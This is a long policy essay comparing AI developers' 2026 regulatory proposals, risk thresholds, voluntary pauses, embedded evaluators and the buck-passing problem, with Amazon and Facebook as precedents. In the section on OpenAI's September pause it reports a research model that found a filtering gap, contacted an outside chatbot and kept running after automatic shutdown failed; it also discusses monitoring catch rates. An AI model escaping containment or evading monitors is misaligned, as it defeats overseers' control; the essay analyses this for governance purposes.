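Anthropic's proposal is much less specific about how much risk is too much. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage", and a footnote recommends following California's statutory definition, which has figures for deaths and damage. The power to block a model would apply when the model poses a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards. So even with California's figures, a lawmaker would know how bad the harm has to be but not how likely. If an accident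 that would kill 50 people had a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, almost everyone would call the risk significant. At 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths would be 0.005 a year, fewer than many ordinary products cause. Anthropic doesn't say where between these two probabilities a risk becomes "significant".

Anthropic proposes a procedure for measuring risk but does not specify the tests. The developer would assess each of the four risks, publish a risk report at least every six months, and engage an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review and say whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. Anthropic adds the demanding condition that the public information should be enough for an outsider to reach a conclusion similar to that of someone who has seen everything.

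For the consequence, Anthropic offers a menu. An agency could act against four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment, the independent evaluation or both found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

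The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic says lawmakers could start with a lighter version and revisit it as capabilities grow.

### An agency that may not judge for itself

One optional safeguard against overreach, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency seek remedies only for the four violations, not "based on its own assessment of risk".

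This safeguard would determine who defines "significant." Suppose two evaluators examine different models, and each estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack killing more than 50 people. If only the first evaluator calls that chance significant, the agency could act against the first model but not the second, although the two are equally dangerous. The evaluators would be unelected and hired by the developer.

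The agency would still have some power over the second model, because it could find that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time. But that is an indirect way to dispute a conclusion, and it fails if the evaluator was competent but more tolerant of risk than the public is.

Anthropic anticipates part of this problem. It warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also says that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluating itself. The agency's findings would then presumably count as an independent evaluation, so barring it from acting on its own assessment would have little effect. The framework could therefore produce a strong regulator or a weak one, depending on which options are adopted.

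There are good reasons to restrict the agency. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay Amodei published with the framework, calls for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" and notes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. Anthropic had recent experience of this danger, since the Pentagon's ban had come only four months earlier. An official who could block Claude on his own view of the risk would have had an easier way to act against the company than using the supply chain statutes.

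However, Anthropic lists two other safeguards that address spiteful decisions more directly. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge a decision in a fast-track court review. An official who blocked a model out of spite would then have to defend the decision with technical evidence. Limiting the agency's discretion adds little protection against spite, and it also prevents an honest agency from acting on something the evaluator missed.

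Amodei's preferred model for AI regulation, the Federal Aviation Administration, has the discretion that this option would remove. In March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, the agency grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on its own finding of danger. It had earlier delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and it acted only after most other countries had grounded the aircraft. But it did not have to wait for the people who had done the original assessment to change their minds.

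When Anthropic turned its framework into a draft bill, it did include the figures described earlier, $1 billion or 50 people, and it gave evaluators 72 hours to report a danger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the October draft represented the framework's proposals. But the draft requires the risk to be "foreseeable" and "imminent", while the framework only required it to be significant. A model that would probably help somebody build a pathogen within two years poses a significant risk, but a court might well find that it isn't imminent. The draft also drops automated research from the harms that could justify blocking a model. Neither the draft nor the framework specifies how probable the harm must be.

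### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

OpenAI had published its own proposal, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", eight days before Anthropic. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went through it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The principle in the proposal's preamble is strongly deferential to governments: "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules".

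The provisions are less deferential to government. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones before release. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and developers "should remain responsible for deployment decisions". Developers would have to publish the centre's findings and say how they had responded. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

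Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes a team 30 days, and the centre has two teams. If five laboratories submit models in the same week, three of those models can be released untested. Khan observes that the requirement would bind least when the centre has the least capacity, and she suggests giving the centre a limited extension instead. She also sees legitimate value in not letting one government office block a company from reaching its customers, but for the worst risks she considers the lack of any power to stop a release the design's weakest point. Disclosure wouldn't prevent a release the centre had warned against, and liability would apply only after a harm such as a pandemic had occurred.

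Khan's other main criticism is that the blueprint's provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. An engineer who tells a regulator that a model can guide a novice through seven of the ten steps towards a pathogen would not know whether the law protects her, because nobody has said whether that is a severe risk. OpenAI doesn't define "critical safety incident" either. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later regulators had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

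OpenAI could have filled part of this gap with its Preparedness Framework, which defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if OpenAI thought Congress should choose the figure, suggesting one would have given lawmakers something specific to debate and left them free to choose another.

The blueprint also leaves the measurements for later. The centre and the companies would together develop methods for tracking recursive self-improvement, using data the companies supply. Khan argues that whoever defines that benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral statute that relies on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. She accepts that most of the expertise is inside the laboratories, and she proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and giving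 the public body the final say over the text.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November would give government more power than either of the June proposals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles. Developers would assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, not only at release. Government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories, as bank supervisors do inside banks. Developers would have to observe a waiting period before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one. Finally, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept pace.

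Amodei put the waiting period at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. How much this would slow development depends on how often new models are finished. Suppose a laboratory finishes a much better model every 120 days, or three a year, and immediately uses each one to help build the next. If no progress could be made on the next model during the wait, each cycle would take 180 to 210 days, and the laboratory would finish about two models a year. In practice, its staff would keep working with the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller. Even if AI comes to do nearly all of the research, the slowdown would be smaller than this calculation suggests if the older model is almost as good as the new one.

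Legislators would still have to settle the hard questions of how much more capable a model must be to start the clock, and how much safety is enough to let a model past a capability threshold. But a government that can block training has a reason to answer them and the power to enforce its answers, which it would lack under OpenAI's blueprint.

Amodei also wants the courts to keep their role. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can build on, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic of Anthropic's policy work, agrees with both points. Under ordinary liability law, a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A court decides what was reasonable, which also gives a public definition of harm, but only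 after someone has been hurt.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's statement of the same day is based on two principles quoted by Downes: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and progress past each threshold should require proof that the safeguards are sufficient. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

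Monitorability is a sensible place to start because it is tied to a recognisable harm. Once people can't tell what a model is doing, they can't correct it. A monitorability threshold also needs a number. Suppose a company runs a million AI agents a day, one run in 100,000 involves something harmful, and its monitoring catches 95% of those. That leaves one undetected case every two days. Whether the models still count as monitorable depends on what the agents have access to and how much harm people will accept.

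The measure of progress would be perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it eight days before the statement. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

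Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

That is close to the one figure OpenAI has offered. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though Pachocki wrote that he did not know what those capabilities would be. He proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not propose 0.68 or 0.7 as the limit, but the range is a forecast of where trouble may start, and Altman and Brockman could have suggested it as a provisional first limit and invited objections.

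Davidmanheim has already objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 910 for each. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, the first scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.50, which appears to be far past a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The laboratories would also have to test on the same text, which none of their models had seen before. These problems are annoying, but regulators of other industries solve harder ones.

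More fundamentally, perplexity measures general ability, not danger. A developer could remove virology papers from a model's training data and hardly change its score, while making it much less useful to someone who wants a pathogen. The score also describes the model before the further training that turns it into a capable agent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than counting computing power, since laboratories keep getting more out of the same computing power. That seems right, so perplexity would be a better test of which developers a law should cover than Anthropic's 10²⁵ operations. It would still be a poor test of which models to block.

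### Whether anyone knows enough to name a number

The companies' best reply is that the science is too young. Amodei made this argument about 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic expected dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so the company supported disclosure laws first. Mowshowitz reports that even in October 2026, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said some ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become legislation. Khan, who objects to vague drafting, agrees that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

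This is a good argument about measurement. A legislature that wrote today's preferred biology test into a statute might regret it within a year. A precise probability threshold could also do harm by encouraging evaluators to produce estimates just below it. Aviation has a long record of accidents that can be used to correct such estimates, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes.

The argument is much weaker for deciding how much risk to accept, which no experiment can settle for AI any more than for aircraft. More research would show whether a model exceeds a given risk limit and some of what people give up by setting a strict one, but they would still have to choose the limit.

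The companies have proposed specific numbers for other things. Anthropic's framework includes 10²⁵ operations, $500 million, $1 billion, six months between risk reports and 15 days to report an incident. These are reasonable guesses, not products of a mature science, and an agency could adjust them. A tolerated probability could be set the same way. A company might write, for instance, that it would treat anything above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable, that its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that it expected the agency to revise the figure annually. The figure would be crude, but an evaluator who thought the true risk was 1 in 500 could no longer call it insignificant.

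Amodei has also partly abandoned the excuse. By June he considered the risks "clearly here" and wanted binding rules, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity. If Anthropic knows enough to ask for a power to block models, it must have some idea of which models it would block.

### Who would end up deciding

The four requests fill in different parts of the definition:

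| | Harm | Threshold | Measurement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, June** | Four categories | "Significant risk", without a probability | Developer's assessment and an independent evaluator's | An agency could block models, perhaps only through a court |
| **OpenAI, June** | Similar, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Severe risk", undefined | Federal evaluation, with methods developed alongside industry | Disclosure and liability; the developer decides on release |
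| **Amodei, November** | Risks from frontier models | Capability thresholds and a wait of 60–90 days | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Power to block training and release |
| **OpenAI, November** | Loss of human control | "Evolving limits", without a figure | Perplexity and monitorability | None named |

Amodei's November plan leaves the most to government. Its thresholds are vague, but a public authority could make them precise and enforce them, and states and courts could go further. Anthropic's June framework could have nearly the same effect if Congress left out its limits on government discretion. If Congress kept them, evaluators hired by the developers would decide what "significant risk" means. A company could then truthfully say it had asked for regulation, even though its own contractor decided whether the regulation applied.

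Under OpenAI's June blueprint, the government would test models and advise developers, but developers would decide whether to release them. The lack of a definition of "severe risk" matters less than it first seems, because even a perfect definition would not stop a release.

In the November statement, Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence may exceed people, but they ask the laboratories to agree on the limits. OpenAI's leaders called for a democratic decision in 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, but admitted they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it. Until somebody designs one, the laboratories would set the limits by agreement among themselves, and a laboratory that refused to agree would not be bound by any limits.

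## Buck-passing: how to tell it from waiting for a rule

Companies keep training models while legislators consider these requests. A company that asks a government to define a harm may sincerely be waiting for a rule, or it may be passing the buck to escape the duty or the blame.

Suppose a ferry owner doesn't know how many passengers his boat can safely carry. If he hires a naval architect to work it out, that is ordinary delegation, because he chooses the architect, can check the figure and is still answerable if the boat sinks. If he asks the harbour authority to set a limit because it has the better right to decide, and carries only 80 people until it does, he is deferring. If he sends the authority exactly the same letter but keeps filling the boat while he waits, he is buck-passing.

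### Why people give decisions away

Political scientists developed the theory of buck-passing to explain how politicians behave. R. Kent Weaver's "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986) argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. It lists passing the buck as one of eight strategies for avoiding blame. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) calls it an agency strategy, in which an official arranges who is formally in charge so that someone else is blamed.

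Morris Fiorina used the same idea in "Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms" (1982) to explain why legislators hand hard questions to agencies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that writing a rule would earn a legislator 10 points of credit from the people it protects and 12 points of blame from the people who pay for it, for a net loss of 2. If she tells an agency to write the rule, she might keep half the credit and only a quarter of the blame, for a net gain of 2 (5 − 3). She therefore prefers to delegate even if the agency writes the same rule she would have written.

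A company that asks for a rule can benefit in a similar way. It gets credit for candour straight away, and whoever picks the threshold gets the blame if it turns out too strict or too lax.

Another of Weaver's strategies, which he called "stop me before I kill again", fits the AI companies better. A politician who thinks a popular benefit is unwise, but knows she would vote for it if asked, supports a rule that takes the choice away from her. The companies say something similar about competition, and VandeHei and Allen headlined their column on the November statements "Stop us, please!" This motive is more sympathetic than dodging blame, but it is a poor excuse for leaving the threshold undefined, because someone who asks to be stopped usually knows what she wants to be stopped from doing.

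### The duty in the meantime

The case against a company that asks for a rule and sets no limit of its own runs as follows:

1. A company that creates a serious risk to other people has a duty to limit it now.
2. Asking government for a rule does not suspend that duty.
3. A company that keeps no interim line is not limiting the risk.

It follows that a company that asks for a rule without keeping an interim line fails in its duty.

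Courts have long accepted something like the first two premises. In 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the masters missed the storm warnings. No law required radios, and most tug companies did not supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Waiting for a statute that required radios would not have been a defense.

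The third premise needs some revision. A company's duty is to keep to a limit, and it can do that without publishing the limit, just as the ferry owner can carry 80 people without telling anyone. But publishing the limit lets other people tell a careful company from one that has only been lucky, and a company that asks for the public's trust while it waits for a rule should be willing to publish its limit.

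### Whether one company can do it alone

A radio was cheap, and a tug that carried one did not make other tugs more dangerous. The AI companies say their situation is different because a laboratory that holds back only lets others take the lead.

This reply is partly right. A laboratory acting alone can limit the risk from its own models, if necessary by not releasing them, but it can't limit the total risk. Its decision to hold back should therefore be judged by whether it would increase the total. Suppose a careful laboratory's model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and a reckless rival's model adds 1 in 100. Together they add about 1.1%. If the careful laboratory withdraws, the total falls to about 1%. Withdrawal would make the public less safe only if the rival's risk then rose above 1.1%, which would mean the careful laboratory's presence had been keeping that risk down.

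Amodei describes how this might happen, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though it is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which would raise the rival's risk.

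So a company can use this reply to justify not stopping, if it has evidence of its good influence. The reply doesn't excuse any company from saying where it would stop, because a company can make that promise conditional on what its rivals do, and in the payoff table discussed earlier such a promise doesn't lower the company's payoff. The reply also doesn't justify skipping precautions that would give up little or none of a company's lead.

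### Amazon and the police

Amazon has asked for a rule on the same product both with and without setting an interim limit of its own. Its Rekognition software compares a photograph with a database of faces. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, at the default confidence setting of 80%, and got 28 false matches. Amazon answered that police should use 99%. In February 2019 it proposed guidelines for legislation that included the 99% figure. For the next 16 months, while asking for a rule, it kept selling Rekognition to police and only recommended that they use the 99% setting.

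On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software. The company said it hoped this would give Congress enough time to pass appropriate rules. Organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it. Congress passed no such rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

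This looks like honest deference. Amazon named the use, stopped it, set a date, and kept the restriction in place when the date passed without a law. IBM had left the facial recognition business two days before Amazon's announcement, and the day after it Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. Clearview AI, which specialises in facial recognition, kept selling to police, so the companies that held back lost some of the market to a less cautious one, but Amazon's software stopped contributing to wrongful arrests.

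It is a hard example because the moratorium's scope was less clear than it seemed. Amazon did not say at the outset whether "police" included federal agencies. Its service terms later limited the moratorium to face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons and nudity. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium and pointed out that the software has many features besides comparing faces. Its denial may well be true, but outsiders had to rely on a government inventory and Amazon's reading of its own terms. Amazon itself may have struggled to check. A few months before the moratorium, Andy Jassy, who then ran its cloud business, told PBS's *Frontline* that he didn't think the company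 knew how many police departments used the technology.

The moratorium also took some pressure off Congress, as any good interim limit does. Microsoft's version handled this better because it tied the limit to a law from the start, so Congress could not wait for it to run out.

### The accord of 29 September

Between August and November 2026, the AI companies accepted several limits of their own while asking for public ones. The companies' own limits differed a good deal in what they restricted and who could check compliance.

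| | What it bound | For how long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | Procedures for monitoring and audit | Open-ended | Auditors who work with each company |
| **OpenAI's August pause** | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI validated its fixes | OpenAI |
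| **Anthropic's delay** | Initial training of its next model | Six weeks | Anthropic, perhaps its evaluators |
| **Anthropic's embedded evaluators** | Outsiders' access | Ongoing, at Anthropic's discretion | The evaluators, subject to redactions |

The accord has the widest reach. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers. Each company must monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to a committee of its board.

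None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company that intends to accept a great deal of risk can pass. The accord also leaves open who may do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that it does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest, and that an auditor might have helped design the controls it reviews. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does lack these provisions.

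Trump called the accord "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Hood would recognise a risk here, because another kind of strategy he describes is to adopt procedures that are easy to defend, so that after an accident everyone involved can show that they followed the steps.

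Governments pass the buck too, as they did with the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Trump's reason was that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to understand. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that advances in the technology had made an earlier congressional report's proposals obsolete. Nobody set a threshold, though both sides had respectable reasons for deferring to the other. The companies said that elected officials should decide because they are elected, while the officials left the decision to the companies because the companies understand the models.

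The accord still has some value. It gives Congress a text to build on, and it concedes that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time". It also got companies that had shown less interest than Anthropic in outside scrutiny to accept it in principle.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's pauses restricted more substantial work. In August it stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold after that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, before release is considered. A threshold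 that OpenAI had written down in advance therefore helped to slow it down, as an interim line should.

According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Liu also reports that sceptics asked how outsiders could verify that OpenAI had finished its safety work. Some wondered whether a laboratory might call a pause a safety measure when a training run was going badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the two kinds of pause would look much the same from outside.

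The September pause was broader. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. It also decided to abandon the research model's training and start a new run.

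Work would resume once OpenAI had validated its own fixes and done more adversarial testing. A stated condition is better than none, but OpenAI both set this one and judged whether it had been met.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in early September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, and that agreement might be hard to reach. Two weeks later, OpenAI paused without an agreement. But a pause of a few weeks to repair a faulty shutdown serves the company's own interests, unlike giving up the lead for a year.

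### Six weeks and six evaluators

Anthropic's six-week delay, which had no published trigger, looks short given the danger Amodei himself has described. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and that an extra year or two of preparation could greatly reduce the risk.

The embedded evaluators are the better commitment, because they give outsiders a way to check the others. Since October, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access matters. The Hugging Face incident arose during development, so a test of the finished model shortly before release could not have caught it. (Apollo is moving into this work itself.)

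Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR may publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can remove confidential material before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and say where they rested on redacted material. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible worry in a race, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

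*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No", mainly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons to put the arrangement into law but weaker reasons to dismiss it, since an evaluator that Anthropic removed could say so publicly.

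Anthropic admits some of the weaknesses. It pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also provides evaluators, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It also says that the safety of Anthropic's models "remains our responsibility", which a company passing the buck would be unlikely to volunteer.

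The evaluators have no defined limit to check Anthropic against. Part of their job is to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and since February those have not included a promise to stop in a close race. If Anthropic released a dangerous model, METR could still accurately report that the company had kept every commitment.

### A promise to stop

A company's duty to limit a risk grows with how large it believes the risk to be. A laboratory that sincerely thought its models harmless would be mistaken if it raced ahead. Amodei thinks AI models could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so he has less excuse than his rivals for leaving his own limit vague, even though his company gave METR access.

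In his essay of 30 November, Amodei came close to stating an interim line. He wrote that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise to stop unilaterally is broader than anything in the company's safety framework, but it is impossible to check because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Amodei could turn it into an interim line by writing down which findings would change his mind and asking METR to report if they turn up.

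## What happened when social media companies asked for speech rules

Mark Zuckerberg made much the same request in March 2019 for Facebook, which was then deciding what more than two billion people could post. Germany had already passed a law on online speech, and Britain and the European Union have since passed their own, so there is now a record of what happens when a technology company asks governments to help define harm.

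### Four areas and no baseline

In *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, Zuckerberg asked for new rules on harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability (moving one's data to another service). He wrote that lawmakers often told him Facebook had too much power over speech, "and frankly I agree". He added that people designing the system from scratch would not ask companies to make these judgments alone.

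He was most specific about privacy, where he wanted more countries to adopt laws like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with sanctions for companies such as his own. On elections, he asked for common standards for verifying political advertisers, and for laws that covered divisive issues as well as candidates.

He was much vaguer about harmful content. He suggested that outside bodies might set standards and measure companies against them, and that regulation might "set baselines for what's prohibited" and require systems that keep harmful content to a minimum. He proposed no baseline himself, but he wanted every major service to publish quarterly figures on the content it removed, to help people see where the baselines should be. OpenAI did much the same with perplexity seven years later, offering a measurement and leaving others to set the threshold.

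Zuckerberg's article appeared two weeks after a gunman livestreamed his murders at a Christchurch mosque on Facebook. Within days, Australia's parliament rushed through a law that threatened executives with prison if their companies were slow to remove such videos. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, writing in Lawfare, called the law terrible and thought Zuckerberg should perhaps have been more specific about what he was asking for.

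Facebook kept its own limits in the meantime, so it did fairly well on the interim-line test. In February 2020 Zuckerberg said that without regulation the company would "continue doing our best" and look for harmful posts proactively. It had 35,000 people reviewing content at the time, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg calls for more regulation of online content*.

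### The laws Facebook had opposed

Facebook had resisted both of the European laws that came closest to Zuckerberg's request. Four weeks before his article recommended the GDPR to the world, the Observer published leaked documents that showed the company lobbying politicians in several countries against data protection rules, including the draft of that law. In April 2018, a year before the article and a month before the GDPR took effect, Facebook confirmed that it was ending its Irish subsidiary's contracts with about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, whom the GDPR would otherwise have protected.

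In 2017 Facebook told German legislators that their bill on online hate speech would encourage it to delete lawful posts. It added that the state should not shift its own failures and responsibility onto private companies.

The 2019 article did not mention that Facebook had spent years fighting the law it now recommended, though companies can change their minds and the objection to the German bill had merit.

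### A preference for procedures

Eleven months later, Facebook explained what it wanted on speech in a white paper by Bickert (2020), who ran the company's content policy. *Charting a Way Forward* set out three ways to regulate content outside the United States. Governments could require certain systems and procedures, set performance targets for companies, or tell companies which legal speech to remove. Facebook generally preferred the first. The procedures would include a user-friendly way to report posts, notice to users whose posts the company removes, a channel for appeals, and regular public reports.

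Bickert makes a good case against crude targets. She describes how Facebook built a tool that found terrorist propaganda that had gone unnoticed for years, which raised the company's average removal time. Suppose the company removes 900 new posts, each an hour after it appears, and the tool then finds 100 posts that are two years old. Removing those as well raises the average from one hour to about 73 days, even though the site now has less propaganda. If the company faced fines for a high average, it would have been better off not building the tool.

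She prefers to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to prohibited content, because one hateful post seen by millions matters more than twenty that nobody sees. But she concedes that a prevalence target would tempt companies to define harmful content more narrowly.

She never quite says whether regulation should define harmful content. She points out that democracies disagree about hate speech and even about what counts as terrorism, that courts take months over decisions moderators must make in hours, and that moderators often have only the text of a post. She therefore advises any government that wants to write definitions to make them workable at scale and flexible enough for changing slang. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the definitions with Facebook for as long as governments find it hard to follow. Silicon Republic's *Facebook's VP of global policy on the future of content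 moderation* reports that the company's executives were quick to call the paper a conversation starter, "not a list of demands".

### The Oversight Board

While Facebook waited for governments to set rules, it set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals. Zuckerberg had mentioned in 2019 that the company was creating an independent body for this purpose, and the board began taking cases in October 2020.

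The Board can order the company to restore or remove a particular post, and the company has promised to obey unless doing so would break the law. The Board judges posts by the company's rules and values, and by international human rights norms. It can also recommend changes to the rules. The company must answer these recommendations publicly but may reject them.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, funded the Oversight Board by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and adding $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the board's members, so Meta can't withhold a member's salary as punishment for an awkward ruling, but it can decide not to add more money to the trust.

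The Board can't order Meta to change much of what matters, including how its algorithms rank posts, how it sells advertising, and how many moderators it employs. By the end of 2021 it had published 20 decisions and overruled the company in 14 of them, but users had sent it more than a million appeals, so only about 1 in 50,000 had led to a decision.

The Oversight Board's best-known decision concerned Donald Trump. Facebook suspended his account indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then asked the Board to rule on the suspension. In May the Board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him but found that the company's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. By imposing a vague penalty and referring the case, the Board wrote, Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities". The Board gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook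 chose a two-year suspension.

The Board could send the decision back because it could compare the decision with Facebook's rules. If an AI developer set up a similar board without first writing down its thresholds, the members would have little to enforce.

### Germany borrows its criminal code

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, explains that it listed 22 offences already in the criminal code, such as defamation and calls for violence, and created no new ones. Large social networks had to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and decide most doubtful cases within seven days. They faced fines of up to €50 million.

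Parliament named the harms, but company employees decided which posts met the definitions. The government's explanatory memorandum defined a post as manifestly unlawful if people could see that it was illegal without an in-depth examination. Heldt notes that this does not specify when an examination becomes "in depth". Judges normally interpret such terms, and many German scholars objected that the law had handed this job to private firms.

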